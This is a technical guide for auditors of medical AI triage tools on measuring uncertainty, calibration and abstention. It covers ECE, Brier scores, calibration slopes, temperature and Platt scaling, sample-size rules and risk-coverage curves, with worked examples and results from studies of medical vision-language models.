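While a model processes a case, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called hidden states. A probe is a small separate model, often just a weighted sum, that developers train to predict uncertainty from these numbers. In one version from *Reverse Probing* (2026), which deals with clinical text, the researchers ask the language model to explain each sentence of a clinical summary ten times and calculate the semantic entropy of the explanations. They then train the probe to predict that entropy from the hidden states. The trained probe needs only a single run of the model and no sampling.

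Probes take little compute to run but require the most access, since the auditor needs both the hidden states and a set of examples to train on. A probe trained on semantic entropy is also likely to give low uncertainty scores to errors that the model repeats consistently, as semantic entropy does.

### What a buyer can run

The table shows the AUROC that Seifi and colleagues measured for several methods, by length of answer. They did not test probes.

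| Method | Runs | Access needed | Short answers | One sentence | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | Text | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Highest token entropy | 1 | Token probabilities | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Same, from a run at higher temperature | 2 | Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| P(true) | 2 | Token probabilities | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 11 | Text, if the software counts answers | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
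| Kernel language entropy, ten samples | 11 | Text | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Kernel language entropy refines semantic entropy by using degrees of similarity between answers instead of separate groups. The researchers also tried a combined method that used token entropy for answers of up to five words and P(true) for longer ones, and flagged every case in which the model replied "unknown" when given that option. This method took three runs and had the highest average AUROC, 0.79.

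A buyer who sees only the final text can't use that combination or any other method that reads token probabilities or hidden states. The remaining options are stated confidence, which is among the weakest methods, and repeated sampling, which takes a lot of compute. Repeated sampling fails if the vendor has fixed the temperature so low that the product returns the same answer every time it runs on the same case. The entropy is then 0 for every patient, which can easily be mistaken for perfect confidence. If the product returns only a flag, there may be nothing to score.

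Some closed models still allow confidence scores to be calculated from token probabilities. Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, used these probabilities for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Mini through the company's programming interface, although Seifi and colleagues describe them as unavailable for closed models. A hospital should ask whether its own product's interface provides them. If it doesn't, the vendor would have to calculate the scores under the auditor's supervision.

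### How well the scores work on medical images

Fazla and colleagues ran the broadest medical comparison of these methods, testing eight of them on 12 VLMs. They used 1,680 multiple-choice questions, 210 for each of eight imaging types: CT, MRI, X-ray, endoscopy, histopathology (tissue under a microscope), other microscopy, photographs of the retina and close-up images of skin. Each model answered every question ten times for each of up to four orderings of the options. Three of the methods used token probabilities, two used agreement between answers and one combined the two approaches. The other two used another model to convert each answer into a list of numbers, then measured how far apart the lists were. The comparison did not include stated confidence, P(true) or probes.

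The models answered only 33.9% to 47.0% of the questions correctly. Using the probability of the chosen option's letter as the confidence score was among the best methods for ranking right answers above wrong ones in 11 of the 12 models, although it needs only one run. Its AUROC reached 0.72 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the most accurate model, but was only 0.58 and 0.55 for the two versions of MedGemma, which Google built for medicine.

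No method was best throughout. The letter probability ranked answers well, but for several models its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was among the worst. Several methods produce numbers with no upper limit, so the researchers rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, using the highest values seen on 1,000 other questions. A different rescaling would change the calibration errors but leave the ranking of answers almost unchanged.

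How informative the uncertainty scores were depended more on the imaging type than on the method. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was right on 69.3% of MRI questions, and its scores were also most informative there. On endoscopy and histopathology its accuracy was 34.2% and 32.3%, and no method had an AUROC much above chance. In 74 of the 96 combinations of model and method, accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of at least 0.5 across the imaging types. Each correlation rests on only eight points, and for Molmo-7B the letter probability showed the opposite pattern. Still, the usual pattern is a problem for triage, because the scores tend to fail on the kinds of image the model most often gets wrong, where a hospital most needs a warning.

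This may help explain why Sadanandan and Behzadan got a much better result from token probabilities. Their model had been fine-tuned for the task, answered yes-or-no questions and was right nine times out of ten.

### Removing the right answer

Fazla and colleagues then changed the questions in two ways. When they added the option "None of the options is correct" and left the right answer in place, accuracy fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points. When they replaced the right answer with the new option, making "none" the correct choice, accuracy fell by 12.3 to 32.7 points.

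For a score to stay as well calibrated as before, average uncertainty should rise by about as many points as accuracy falls. The table shows results from the second version for five of the models, with uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, right answer replaced | Change in uncertainty, letter probability | Change in uncertainty, sample consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
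| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.0% | 31.4% | +2.4 | +11.3 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 43.0% | 30.7% | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.2% | 9.5% | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| MedGemma-4B | 37.2% | 6.4% | +2.1 | +0.9 |
| Molmo-7B | 33.9% | 1.6% | −28.3 | −3.5 |

"None" was always the correct answer in this version, so accuracy is the share of questions for which the model chose it. Molmo-7B almost never chose it and, measured by letter probability, was more confident in its wrong answers than it had been on the original questions. The main exception is Qwen2.5-VL-72B, whose repeated answers disagreed noticeably more once the correct option was removed. Its letter probability barely changed, even though letter probability was the better method on the original questions.

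The test is artificial, and part of the collapse may come from a general bias against picking "none". But it imitates a common situation in triage, where a patient's real problem is not on the tool's list of findings. An auditor can run the test on any product that chooses from a list by including cases whose correct finding is missing from it.

Uncertainty on the original question was more useful than uncertainty on the altered one. Initially correct answers were more likely to become wrong after the change if their original uncertainty was higher. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the letter probability predicted these reversals with an AUROC of 0.80 when "none" was only added and 0.65 when it replaced the right answer; for GPT-4.1-Mini, the values were 0.77 and 0.63. Fazla and colleagues do not consider this reliable enough to predict individual reversals. The original uncertainty could still help an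 auditor choose which correct answers to retest, and this result fits the finding that entropy predicts which answers change after rewording.

### Training a model to state better confidence

Stated confidence would be the most convenient score if it were accurate, so some researchers train models to state it more accurately. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B this way. They presented each training question in four forms, combining the real image or a black one with the original or altered answer options. The model answered each form ten times, and the share of right answers became the target for its stated confidence, so a model that was right seven times should state 0.7.

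The training penalizes the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and this target. The difference is squared so that the expected penalty is smallest when the stated confidence, c, equals the probability, p, that the answer is right. The expected penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², so exaggerating confidence increases it. Three further terms pull confidence towards 0.5 unless there is evidence for a higher or lower value, make it change between the four forms by as much as accuracy does, and keep the model's answers close to those it gave before.

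For MedGemma-4B, trained on 4,000 questions from a collection called OmniMedVQA, the results on three test sets were:

| Test set | Accuracy after training | Calibration error, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 80.5% | 0.146 → 0.184 | 0.628 → 0.926 |
| PMC-VQA | 46.3% | 0.445 → 0.097 | 0.533 → 0.640 |
| MedXpertQA | 23.4% | 0.656 → 0.184 | 0.486 → 0.514 |

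Senoglu and colleagues summarize this as a reduction in calibration error of at least 60%, which is true of the average over the three sets, but the error increased on OmniMedVQA. SteerConf, which prompts the untrained model several times with different degrees of caution, had an error of only 0.050 on that set, but its AUROC was 0.693. The two measures can conflict because a model that is right 70% of the time and always gives 70% as its confidence has no calibration error, yet its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. For triage, the trained model's scores would be more useful on this set despite the larger error.

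The AUROC of 0.926 comes from training and testing on questions from the same collection, OmniMedVQA. When the researchers trained the model on PMC-VQA instead, its AUROC was 0.728 on OmniMedVQA and 0.660 on PMC-VQA. Removing the training term that compares the four forms, and ties changes in confidence to changes in accuracy, lowered the AUROC on OmniMedVQA from 0.926 to 0.736.

Training reduced wrong recommendations on MedXpertQA from 76 to 25 per 100 cases in a simulated advisory system that made a recommendation only when confidence was high enough. Since the AUROC on that set was close to chance, the improvement must come almost entirely from making fewer recommendations, not from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

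### Evidence on newer models

Most of these results come from open models and from questions with a fixed set of answers. Fixed answers are easier to score, but patients and clinicians often want free text, which can be partly right. The only closed model in the comparison by Fazla and colleagues is GPT-4.1-Mini, from 2025. Dolphin and Knowles tested newer commercial models on free-text diagnoses but left out the flagship models because of cost and access. Their work covers only stated confidence, as do the ChatGPT Health and psychiatric triage studies described earlier, which used text cases.

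Results from small open models may carry over better for some methods than for others. P(true) improved with model size, so it could work better on a flagship model than the figures above suggest, if the vendor provides token probabilities. Seifi and colleagues found no such improvement for stated confidence, the easiest score for a buyer to get.

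## Testing whether confidence matches reality

A confidence score is well calibrated if P(right | confidence = c) = c for every score c the tool gives, where the left side is the share of right answers among the cases with that score. The definition applies to groups of cases, so one wrong answer at 0.9 doesn't show that the tool is miscalibrated, but 40 wrong answers out of 100 at that score do.

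Machine-learning researchers usually test a tool's confidence in its answer, while clinical statisticians test the predicted risk of an event, such as the scan being urgent. For a yes-or-no tool, each number can be converted into the other. If the tool is 97% confident that a scan is urgent, the predicted risk of urgency is also 97%, but if it is 97% confident that the scan is not urgent, the risk is 3%.

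A tool can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham. Framingham had a slightly higher AUROC in 2 million UK patients (0.776 versus 0.771), but it overestimated risk. If doctors treated every man aged 35 to 74 with a predicted risk above 20%, they would treat 206 men per 1,000 using Framingham and 110 using QRISK2.

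### Drawing a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram, which clinical papers call a calibration plot, compares stated confidence with what happened. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* describes the usual construction, which for a triage tool works like this:

1. Run the tool on cases with known answers, and record the confidence and whether the answer was right.
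2. Sort the cases by confidence and divide them into bins, for example ten bins with equal numbers of cases.
3. For each bin, calculate the mean confidence and the share of right answers.
4. Plot one point per bin, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis.
5. Draw the diagonal on which the two are equal. Points below it mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence.

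The invented tool described earlier flagged 925 of 10,000 chest X-rays, of which 450 were urgent. Suppose it attaches one of two confidence levels to each flag:

| Confidence | Flagged scans | Urgent scans expected | Urgent scans found | Share urgent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 570 | 390 | 65.0% | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 325 | 195 | 60 | 18.5% | 0.42 |
| Total | 925 | 765 | 450 | 48.6% | |

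Both points lie well below the diagonal. A radiologist who sees "95%" would expect one false alarm in 20 but would get about one in three. At "60%", the radiologist would expect most scans to be urgent, but fewer than one in five are. Someone who interrupts another patient's care whenever confidence is above 90% would do so for 210 scans that could have waited.

The order of the scores is still informative, because a scan scored 0.95 is three and a half times as likely to be urgent as one scored 0.60. The radiologist can use the scores to decide which flagged scan to open first, but not how much disruption a flag justifies.

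Bins are a simplification. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a smooth curve fitted to the individual cases, which avoids arbitrary bin edges.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

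Here n_b is the number of cases in the bin and N is the number in all bins. For the flagged scans, ECE = (600/925) × 0.30 + (325/925) × 0.415 = 0.34, so confidence differs from accuracy by 34 percentage points on average.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the scan is urgent and 0 if it isn't:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

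An urgent scan at 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the sum of squared errors, and a non-urgent one adds 0.9025. The 925 flagged scans have a Brier score of 0.319, where 0 is perfect. If the tool's confidence in each of its two groups matched the share of scans that were urgent, 0.65 and 0.185, the score would fall to 0.200. The difference of 0.119 is due to miscalibration. The remaining 0.200 reflects how poorly the two confidence levels separate urgent scans from the rest, and assigning different confidence values to the same groups can't reduce it.

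### The calibration intercept and slope

Clinical prediction studies more often summarize the diagram with two numbers, which statisticians get by regressing the outcome on the prediction. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* gives the model as

logit P(y = 1) = α + β × logit(p), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept α of 0 and a slope β of 1. A negative intercept suggests that the predicted risks are too high overall. A slope below 1 means they are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for blocked coronary arteries that had both problems when tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, with an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63.

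For the flagged scans, α is −1.82 and β is 0.83. A slope of 0.83 would alarm few readers, yet the predictions are off by 34 points. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, found that 30 of 40 papers that reported the slope treated it on its own as a measure of calibration.

The intercept also causes confusion. Some analysts fix the slope at 1 when they estimate the intercept, which changes its value here from −1.82 to −2.22. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, a hospital audit, describes an intercept above 0 as overestimation, the reverse of the usual reading. Readers can avoid these problems if the auditor prints the mean predicted risk and the observed rate next to the intercept.

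Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration:

- Mean calibration requires the average predicted risk to match the overall event rate.
- Weak calibration requires an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.
- Moderate calibration requires the whole curve to follow the diagonal. An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 do not guarantee this.
- Strong calibration requires the right risk for every possible combination of patient characteristics, which they call utopian.

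A buyer should therefore ask for evidence of moderate calibration. The same paper advises against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which is still common in medical papers. The test sorts patients into artificial groups, has little statistical power, and gives a P value that does not indicate the size or direction of any miscalibration.

### How a good figure can mislead

A vendor can get a much better ECE for the invented tool by including the 9,075 scans it did not flag. Suppose the tool is 99% confident that each of these scans is not urgent, and 99.4% of them are not. Its confidence on these scans is then almost perfectly calibrated, and they outnumber the flagged scans by about ten to one. Over all 10,000 scans, ECE falls from 0.34 to 0.036, although nothing about the flags has changed.

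The choice of bins can lower ECE further. With ten bins of equal width, the flags at 0.95 fall into the same bin as the unflagged scans at 0.99. The slight underconfidence on the unflagged scans then cancels part of the overconfidence on the flags, and ECE drops to 0.027.

ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. If the tool were 99.9% confident about the unflagged scans instead of 99%, the ECE with separate bins would still be 0.036. At 99%, the scores imply 91 urgent scans among the unflagged ones, but there are 50, so the tool is underconfident. At 99.9%, they imply only nine, so the tool would be overconfident. A department that used that estimate of nine to decide how soon someone must read the unflagged scans would be planning for less than a fifth of the urgent ones.

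The uninformative score described earlier, which always reports the average (here 0.486), can also have an ECE of 0. The Brier score does not fully solve this problem, because the constant score gets 0.250, better than the 0.319 of the informative but overconfident tool. An auditor should therefore report both measures alongside AUROC, which is 0.5 for the constant score and 0.71 for the two confidence levels.

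Calibration errors in different groups of patients can cancel out. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 answers, each with a confidence of 0.80. It is right on 704 of 800 X-rays taken in the radiology department and on 96 of 200 taken at the bedside with a portable machine. Because it is right 80% of the time overall, ECE is 0, even though it is right only 48% of the time for the bedside patients.

The overall ECE can hide poor calibration among the most urgent (level 1) patients because there are so few of them. If they make up 1% of cases, a gap of 50 percentage points between confidence and accuracy among them adds at most 0.005 to the overall ECE. On a five-level scale, the usual calculation also uses only the probability of the level the tool chose. If the tool places a level 1 patient on level 3, the calculation counts one wrong answer at level 3 and leaves out the probability the tool gave to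 level 1. To test those probabilities, the auditor has to draw a separate diagram for "level 1 or not", using every patient's level 1 probability.

Small samples make a tool look worse calibrated than it is. Because expected calibration error (ECE) adds up absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, chance differences in separate bins never cancel out. A perfectly calibrated tool with confidence near 0.8 would have an ECE of about 0.10 on average if each bin held ten cases, and about 0.01 if each held 1,000.

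### Temperature scaling and other corrections

Developers can correct miscalibrated scores after training, without changing the model. The best-known method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores (logits) by a single number T before converting them into probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, where d is the difference between the two logits, the formula becomes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)).

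When a model chooses between two answers, a difference of 2 between their scores gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 0.88 at temperature T = 1 and 0.73 at T = 2. Developers choose the T that makes the correct answers in a set of labelled cases most probable. For an overconfident model, this T is above 1, which pulls every probability towards 0.5.

Temperature scaling cannot improve the ranking of yes-or-no cases, because dividing every d by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. A wrong answer that scored higher than a right one still does, so AUROC stays the same. With three or more options, the order of cases can change slightly, but the model's preferred answer in each case cannot.

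Temperature scaling can't repair the invented tool either. The flags at 0.60 would need a confidence of 0.185, and no value of T moves a probability across 0.5. Platt scaling can, because it fits an intercept as well as a slope. With the values calculated above, it turns 0.95 into 0.65 and 0.60 into 0.185. The AUROC remains 0.71. The hospital would also have to lower the flagging threshold, because at the old threshold of 0.5, 325 scans would lose their flags, 60 of them urgent.

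Isotonic regression replaces the formula with a series of steps that never go down, so it can follow a curve of any rising shape. Basu, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Calibration-Aware Prompt Learning for Medical Vision-Language Models* that all these methods need labelled cases that resemble those the tool will be used on. A correction fitted at one hospital may therefore fail at another.

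### How overconfident medical vision-language models are

Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of calibration in generative VLMs on medical images, reported in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (visual question answering). They tested eight openly available models from three families, with 2 to 38 billion parameters. The test set combined three public collections, with 2,012 questions about 799 images, most of them radiology scans. Of the questions, 670 were yes-or-no and 1,342 were open-ended.

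In the main test, the confidence score was the share of 20 repeated answers that had the most common meaning. The gap in the table is mean confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap, all questions | Gap, yes-or-no | Gap, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 56.2% | 86.0% | 29.8 | 22.4 | 33.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.5% | 94.3% | 33.8 | 21.4 | 40.0 |
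| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.1% | 95.4% | 30.4 | 21.2 | 34.9 |
| InternVL3-2B | 55.4% | 77.4% | 22.0 | 16.2 | 24.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.8% | 81.1% | 19.2 | 12.8 | 22.5 |
| InternVL3-38B | 54.9% | 76.7% | 21.8 | 6.7 | 29.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 43.4% | 64.0% | 20.6 | 10.6 | 25.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 47.2% | 75.1% | 27.9 | 18.8 | 35.4 |

Every model was overconfident, and more so on open-ended questions than on yes-or-no questions. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones from the same family in only eight of 15 comparisons, and worse in the other seven.

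Byun and colleagues also had the models state their confidence, using six different prompts. One asked only for a percentage. Four others had the model reason step by step first, rate its answer in a separate query, give three guesses with probabilities, or choose a phrase such as "highly likely". The sixth warned the model that it would be punished for confident wrong answers. Only the prompt for three guesses helped consistently, but only slightly. For the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it lowered ECE on free answers from 0.419 to 0.356. Step-by-step reasoning did little for calibration under repeated sampling either, although it made the models generate 20 to 50 times as much text.

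Correcting the scores afterwards worked far better. The next table shows the average results for stated confidence in the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It includes the adaptive calibration error (ACE), which is like ECE but puts the same number of cases in every bin. The researchers prefer ACE for very overconfident models because nearly all of these models' scores are close to 1, which leaves most equal-width bins almost empty.

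| Questions | Measure | Uncorrected | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | ECE | 0.243 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| Yes-or-no | ACE | 0.243 | 0.109 | 0.100 |
| Free answer | ECE | 0.419 | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Free answer | ACE | 0.418 | 0.100 | 0.096 |

A vendor could truthfully report either 0.04 or 0.10 for the same corrected model. The higher figure may be partly due to chance, because the researchers split the questions into five parts for testing, leaving only about 134 yes-or-no questions in each part to spread over the bins.

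As expected, Platt scaling left the AUROC unchanged. When Qwen3-VL-8B's confidence on yes-or-no questions came from repeated sampling, the AUROC was 0.551 both before and after scaling. The corrected scores were much closer to actual accuracy on average, but they still barely distinguished wrong answers from right ones.

A correction can improve the ranking only if it uses new information about each case. Byun and colleagues had the model answer ten times from the original image and ten times from a slightly altered copy, then used these answers to score how much the model depended on the image. They combined this score with the model's confidence in a formula like Platt scaling. AUROC rose by 5.3 points on average and by 7.3 points on free-form answers, and calibration stayed about as good as with the standard corrections. The gains were inconsistent on yes-or-no questions, where adding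 the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits helped more.

The size of the overconfidence on free-text answers is somewhat uncertain because a small language model graded them. On 125 answers that a human expert also graded, the grader rejected 19 of the 77 that the expert accepted and accepted 6 that the expert rejected. Its error rate on ordinary answers is probably lower, because the sample deliberately included every case on which three grading models disagreed. But a grader that is too strict makes the tested models look less accurate, and therefore more overconfident, than they are. The yes-or-no questions largely avoid this problem, and the models were overconfident on those too.

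The models Byun and colleagues tested were also small and general-purpose, and included neither the largest commercial models nor any fine-tuned for medicine. Basu and colleagues tested contrastive medical VLMs in ten combinations of model and data set, and found overconfidence in six and underconfidence in four. On one set of chest X-rays, MedCLIP was right 79% of the time with a mean confidence of 50%, while BioMedCLIP was right 84% of the time with a mean confidence of 95%. PLIP, a model for tissue images, was overconfident on two data sets and underconfident on a third. An auditor can't assume the direction of the error, even for a model that someone else has already tested.

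### How many patients the test needs

Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommended testing a prediction model on at least 100 patients who had the event it predicts, and ideally 200 or more. This was the usual advice for years. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, argue that no fixed number suits every model, and they calculate the sample size from how precise the test results should be.

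Their worked example is a model that predicts which patients in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate, as 43% of them do. The number of patients needed depends on what the study is meant to measure:

| Measure | Target width of the 95% confidence interval | Patients | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.1 | 347 | 149 |
| Observed divided by expected events | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
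| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 | 408 |
| Calibration slope | 0.2 | 2,137 | 918 |

A study just large enough to measure AUROC would therefore have about a third of the patients needed to measure the calibration slope. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* adds calculations for measures that depend on a cut-off, which also need fewer than 949 patients in this example.

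Riley and colleagues show the effect of small samples by simulating tests of a perfectly calibrated model. With 100 patients, the observed rate among those with a predicted risk of 90% ranged from about 60% to 100%. For predicted risks of up to 5%, it ranged from 0% to 30%. With 949 patients, the calibration curves spread over only 5 to 15 percentage points in most places. With 2,137 patients, the spread narrowed to between 5 and 10 points, but Riley and colleagues consider the larger sample hard to justify given the cost.

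The figure of 949 can't be applied directly to triage, where urgent cases are rarer. If 5% of X-rays are urgent, a sample of 949 would include only about 47 urgent ones, and collecting 408 would take more than 8,000 X-rays. Even this is a rough guide, because more patients are needed when the tool's scores are less widely spread. Riley and colleagues provide free software, pmvalsampsize, that does the calculation from the expected event rate, AUROC and distribution of scores. If the distribution is unknown, they suggest a pilot study.

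Aidoc's 280 scans per finding, about 140 of them positive, would meet the old minimum of 100 events but not the 200 often recommended for drawing a calibration curve. Each subgroup that an auditor wants to judge separately needs its own sample. If a tool assigns 0.95 confidence to only 30 bedside X-rays and 65% of them turn out to be urgent, the margin of error on that 65% is about 17 percentage points.

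Fitting a correction takes far fewer cases than testing one. In the study by Byun and colleagues, the combined correction improved little beyond 100 to 200 labelled examples. A vendor can therefore recalibrate a tool on a modest local sample, but the hospital would need a larger, separate sample to confirm that the correction worked.

### What the reporting guidelines cover

Two international guidelines set expectations for studies of prediction models, whether they use AI or older statistics. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, list what authors should report. Several of the 27 items concern calibration:

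- Authors explain how they arrived at the sample size and why it was sufficient.
- They name every measure and plot used to evaluate the model, with calibration as one of the examples given.
- They describe any recalibration and report how the updated model performed.
- They give confidence intervals for the results, including results for key subgroups.

TRIPOD+AI is a reporting guideline and does not prescribe how to test a model. Authors could follow it fully and still disclose that they never measured calibration.

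*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging the quality of a study. Assessors answer 18 questions about how the researchers evaluated a model, then rate the risk that the results are biased. The questions include whether the sample was reasonably large and whether the researchers evaluated performance appropriately, for example by measuring calibration, discrimination and net benefit. Net benefit weighs the patients a model helps against those it sends for unnecessary action. Moons and colleagues suggest that regulators use PROBAST+AI when reviewing software and that healthcare professionals use it before buying software.

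A third question in PROBAST+AI matters especially for triage. Developers often artificially balance urgent and non-urgent cases in their training data, and the assessor checks that the evaluation data were not balanced this way. Suppose a score of 0.95 is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the scans are urgent. In a hospital where 5% are urgent, and scans of each kind look the same as in the test set, the odds of urgency fall by a factor of 19. The same score then corresponds to a probability of 50%.

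Published studies often lack the information that appraisal tools need. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* omits a full assessment with the AI version of PROBAST because many of the studies it reviews did not report details such as calibration and thresholds, so the assessment would mostly have measured missing information.

### What the auditor should report

An audit report should begin by stating where the confidence score comes from, any correction the vendor applied, and the cases used to fit that correction. None of those cases may appear in the test data. If the vendor supplies both raw and corrected scores, the auditor should test both, since the difference shows how much the tool's calibration depends on a correction that may need refitting.

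The main results belong in a table with one row for each urgency level and each important subgroup, and separate rows for flagged and unflagged cases. Each row should contain:

- the number of patients and the number who were urgent
- the mean predicted risk and the observed rate
- the calibration intercept and slope, with confidence intervals
- ECE with the number and type of bins, the Brier score, and AUROC.

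The auditor should include a calibration curve with each row that has enough patients, and a histogram of the scores underneath to show where the curve is based on only a few cases. The curve has to be most precise around the threshold at which the hospital would act. On a five-level scale, the auditor should draw one curve for the probability of each level, starting with the most urgent.

The subgroups should reflect the hospital's own patients and equipment. The malnutrition audit mentioned above compared calibration by race, gender, hospital, hospital type and insurance type. It estimated uncertainty by resampling the patients 100 times and adjusted for the number of comparisons. For triage, the auditor should add age, scanner type, and whether staff took the image at the bedside.

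Some rows, most often those for the rarest emergencies, will have too few patients for the auditor to judge calibration. The auditor should still report these rows, with their wide intervals and a note that calibration is unknown for that group. Merging them into a larger group would hide this uncertainty from the hospital, which could otherwise have a person check every such case until more data arrive.

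## Testing when the tool abstains

A triage tool usually abstains and passes the case to a person when its confidence is below a set threshold. That threshold determines how much work the tool saves and how many emergencies it marks as low priority.

### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of cases on which the tool decides, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases:

coverage = decisions / all cases

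selective risk = wrong decisions / decisions

The second formula allows for different ways of counting errors, as *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) recommends. An auditor therefore first has to choose which decisions and which errors to count.

The hypothetical tool from earlier sections sorted 10,000 chest X-rays, of which 500 were urgent. It flagged 925, including 450 urgent ones. Suppose it clears 8,000 of the other 9,075 because it rates each at least 99% likely to be non-urgent, and abstains on the remaining 1,075. Clearing a scan here means moving it to the back of the queue, which Aidoc's CT tool never does. Of the cleared scans, 30 are urgent.

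This clearing decision has a coverage of 80%. Of the 8,000 scans it cleared, 30 were urgent, which gives a selective risk of 0.375%. Those 30 patients are 6% of the 500 urgent ones, so about one urgent patient in 17 was sent to the back of the queue. A vendor could still truthfully say that more than 99.6% of cleared scans are safe to leave until last.

The selective risk, like accuracy, looks good mainly because urgent scans are rare. A tool that cleared all 10,000 scans would have a selective risk of only 5%, so a hospital that set a tolerance of 5% and checked nothing else would have to accept it. The audit must report both the selective risk among cleared scans and the share of all urgent patients whom the tool cleared.

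Flags need a separate calculation. If they also count as decisions, coverage rises to 89% and selective risk to 5.7%, because the errors then include 475 false alarms as well as the 30 misses. A vendor could then lower the selective risk by reducing false alarms, without finding any more emergencies.

### Building the risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage at every possible threshold. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) builds it one case at a time. The auditor sorts the n cases from highest to lowest confidence. For the first i cases, the coverage is i/n, and the selective risk is the number of errors among them divided by i.

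For the clearing decision, the auditor sorts scans by the tool's confidence that they are not urgent. Five points on the invented tool's curve are:

| Tool clears | Scans cleared | Urgent among them | Selective risk | Share of all urgent patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of at least 99.9% | 4,000 | 4 | 0.10% | 0.8% |
| Confidence of at least 99.5% | 6,000 | 12 | 0.20% | 2.4% |
| Confidence of at least 99% | 8,000 | 30 | 0.375% | 6% |
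| All unflagged scans | 9,075 | 50 | 0.55% | 10% |
| All scans | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 100% |

If the tool's score is informative, selective risk falls as the tool clears fewer scans, whereas with a useless score the risk would stay near 5% however many scans the tool cleared.

Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, which is the average selective risk over evenly spaced levels of coverage. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, this estimates how well the tool would do if someone picked the coverage at random. A hospital runs a tool at one threshold, so the average includes many settings the hospital would never use. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) objects to a variant that subtracts the best achievable area, because the variant is meant to measure only how well the scores rank cases but still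 changes with the tool's overall accuracy.

Coverage at target risk, a term from *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), is a more direct figure for a buyer. The hospital states the risk it will tolerate, and the auditor reports how many cases the tool can decide within that limit.

### What a missed emergency costs

The tolerable risk depends on how bad a miss is compared with the work of avoiding it. Suppose a prompt human read costs 1 unit and a missed emergency costs 200. For a scan with probability p of being urgent, the expected costs are:

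- 200p if the tool clears it
- 1 if a person reads it.

Clearing a scan is the better choice when 200p < 1, so the tool may put a scan at the back of the queue only when p, the chance of urgency, is below 0.5%. If a miss counted as much as 1,000 reads, the limit would be 0.1%.

This reasoning goes back to a rule that Chow published in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class version, where p is the probability that a case is positive and c is the cost of a human decision divided by the cost of an error. The tool decides "negative" if p is below c, "positive" if p is above 1 − c, and otherwise passes the case to a person. This version treats both kinds of error as equally costly. With c at 0.5%, the tool could flag a scan only if it were more than 99.5% likely to be urgent, which makes no sense when a false alarm costs little.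 If a false alarm cost as much as two human reads, flagging would have a lower expected cost than abstaining when 2(1 − p) < 1, that is, when p is above 50%. A person would then sort the scans between 0.5% and 50%.

The rule applies to the risk of each scan, not the average risk. Of the 2,000 scans with confidence between 99% and 99.5%, 18 are urgent, or 0.9%, even though the average risk at the 99% threshold looks acceptable at 0.375%. Clearing those scans saves 2,000 reads but adds 18 misses, which are as bad as 3,600 extra reads. The hospital should set the threshold at 99.5% and accept a coverage of 60%.

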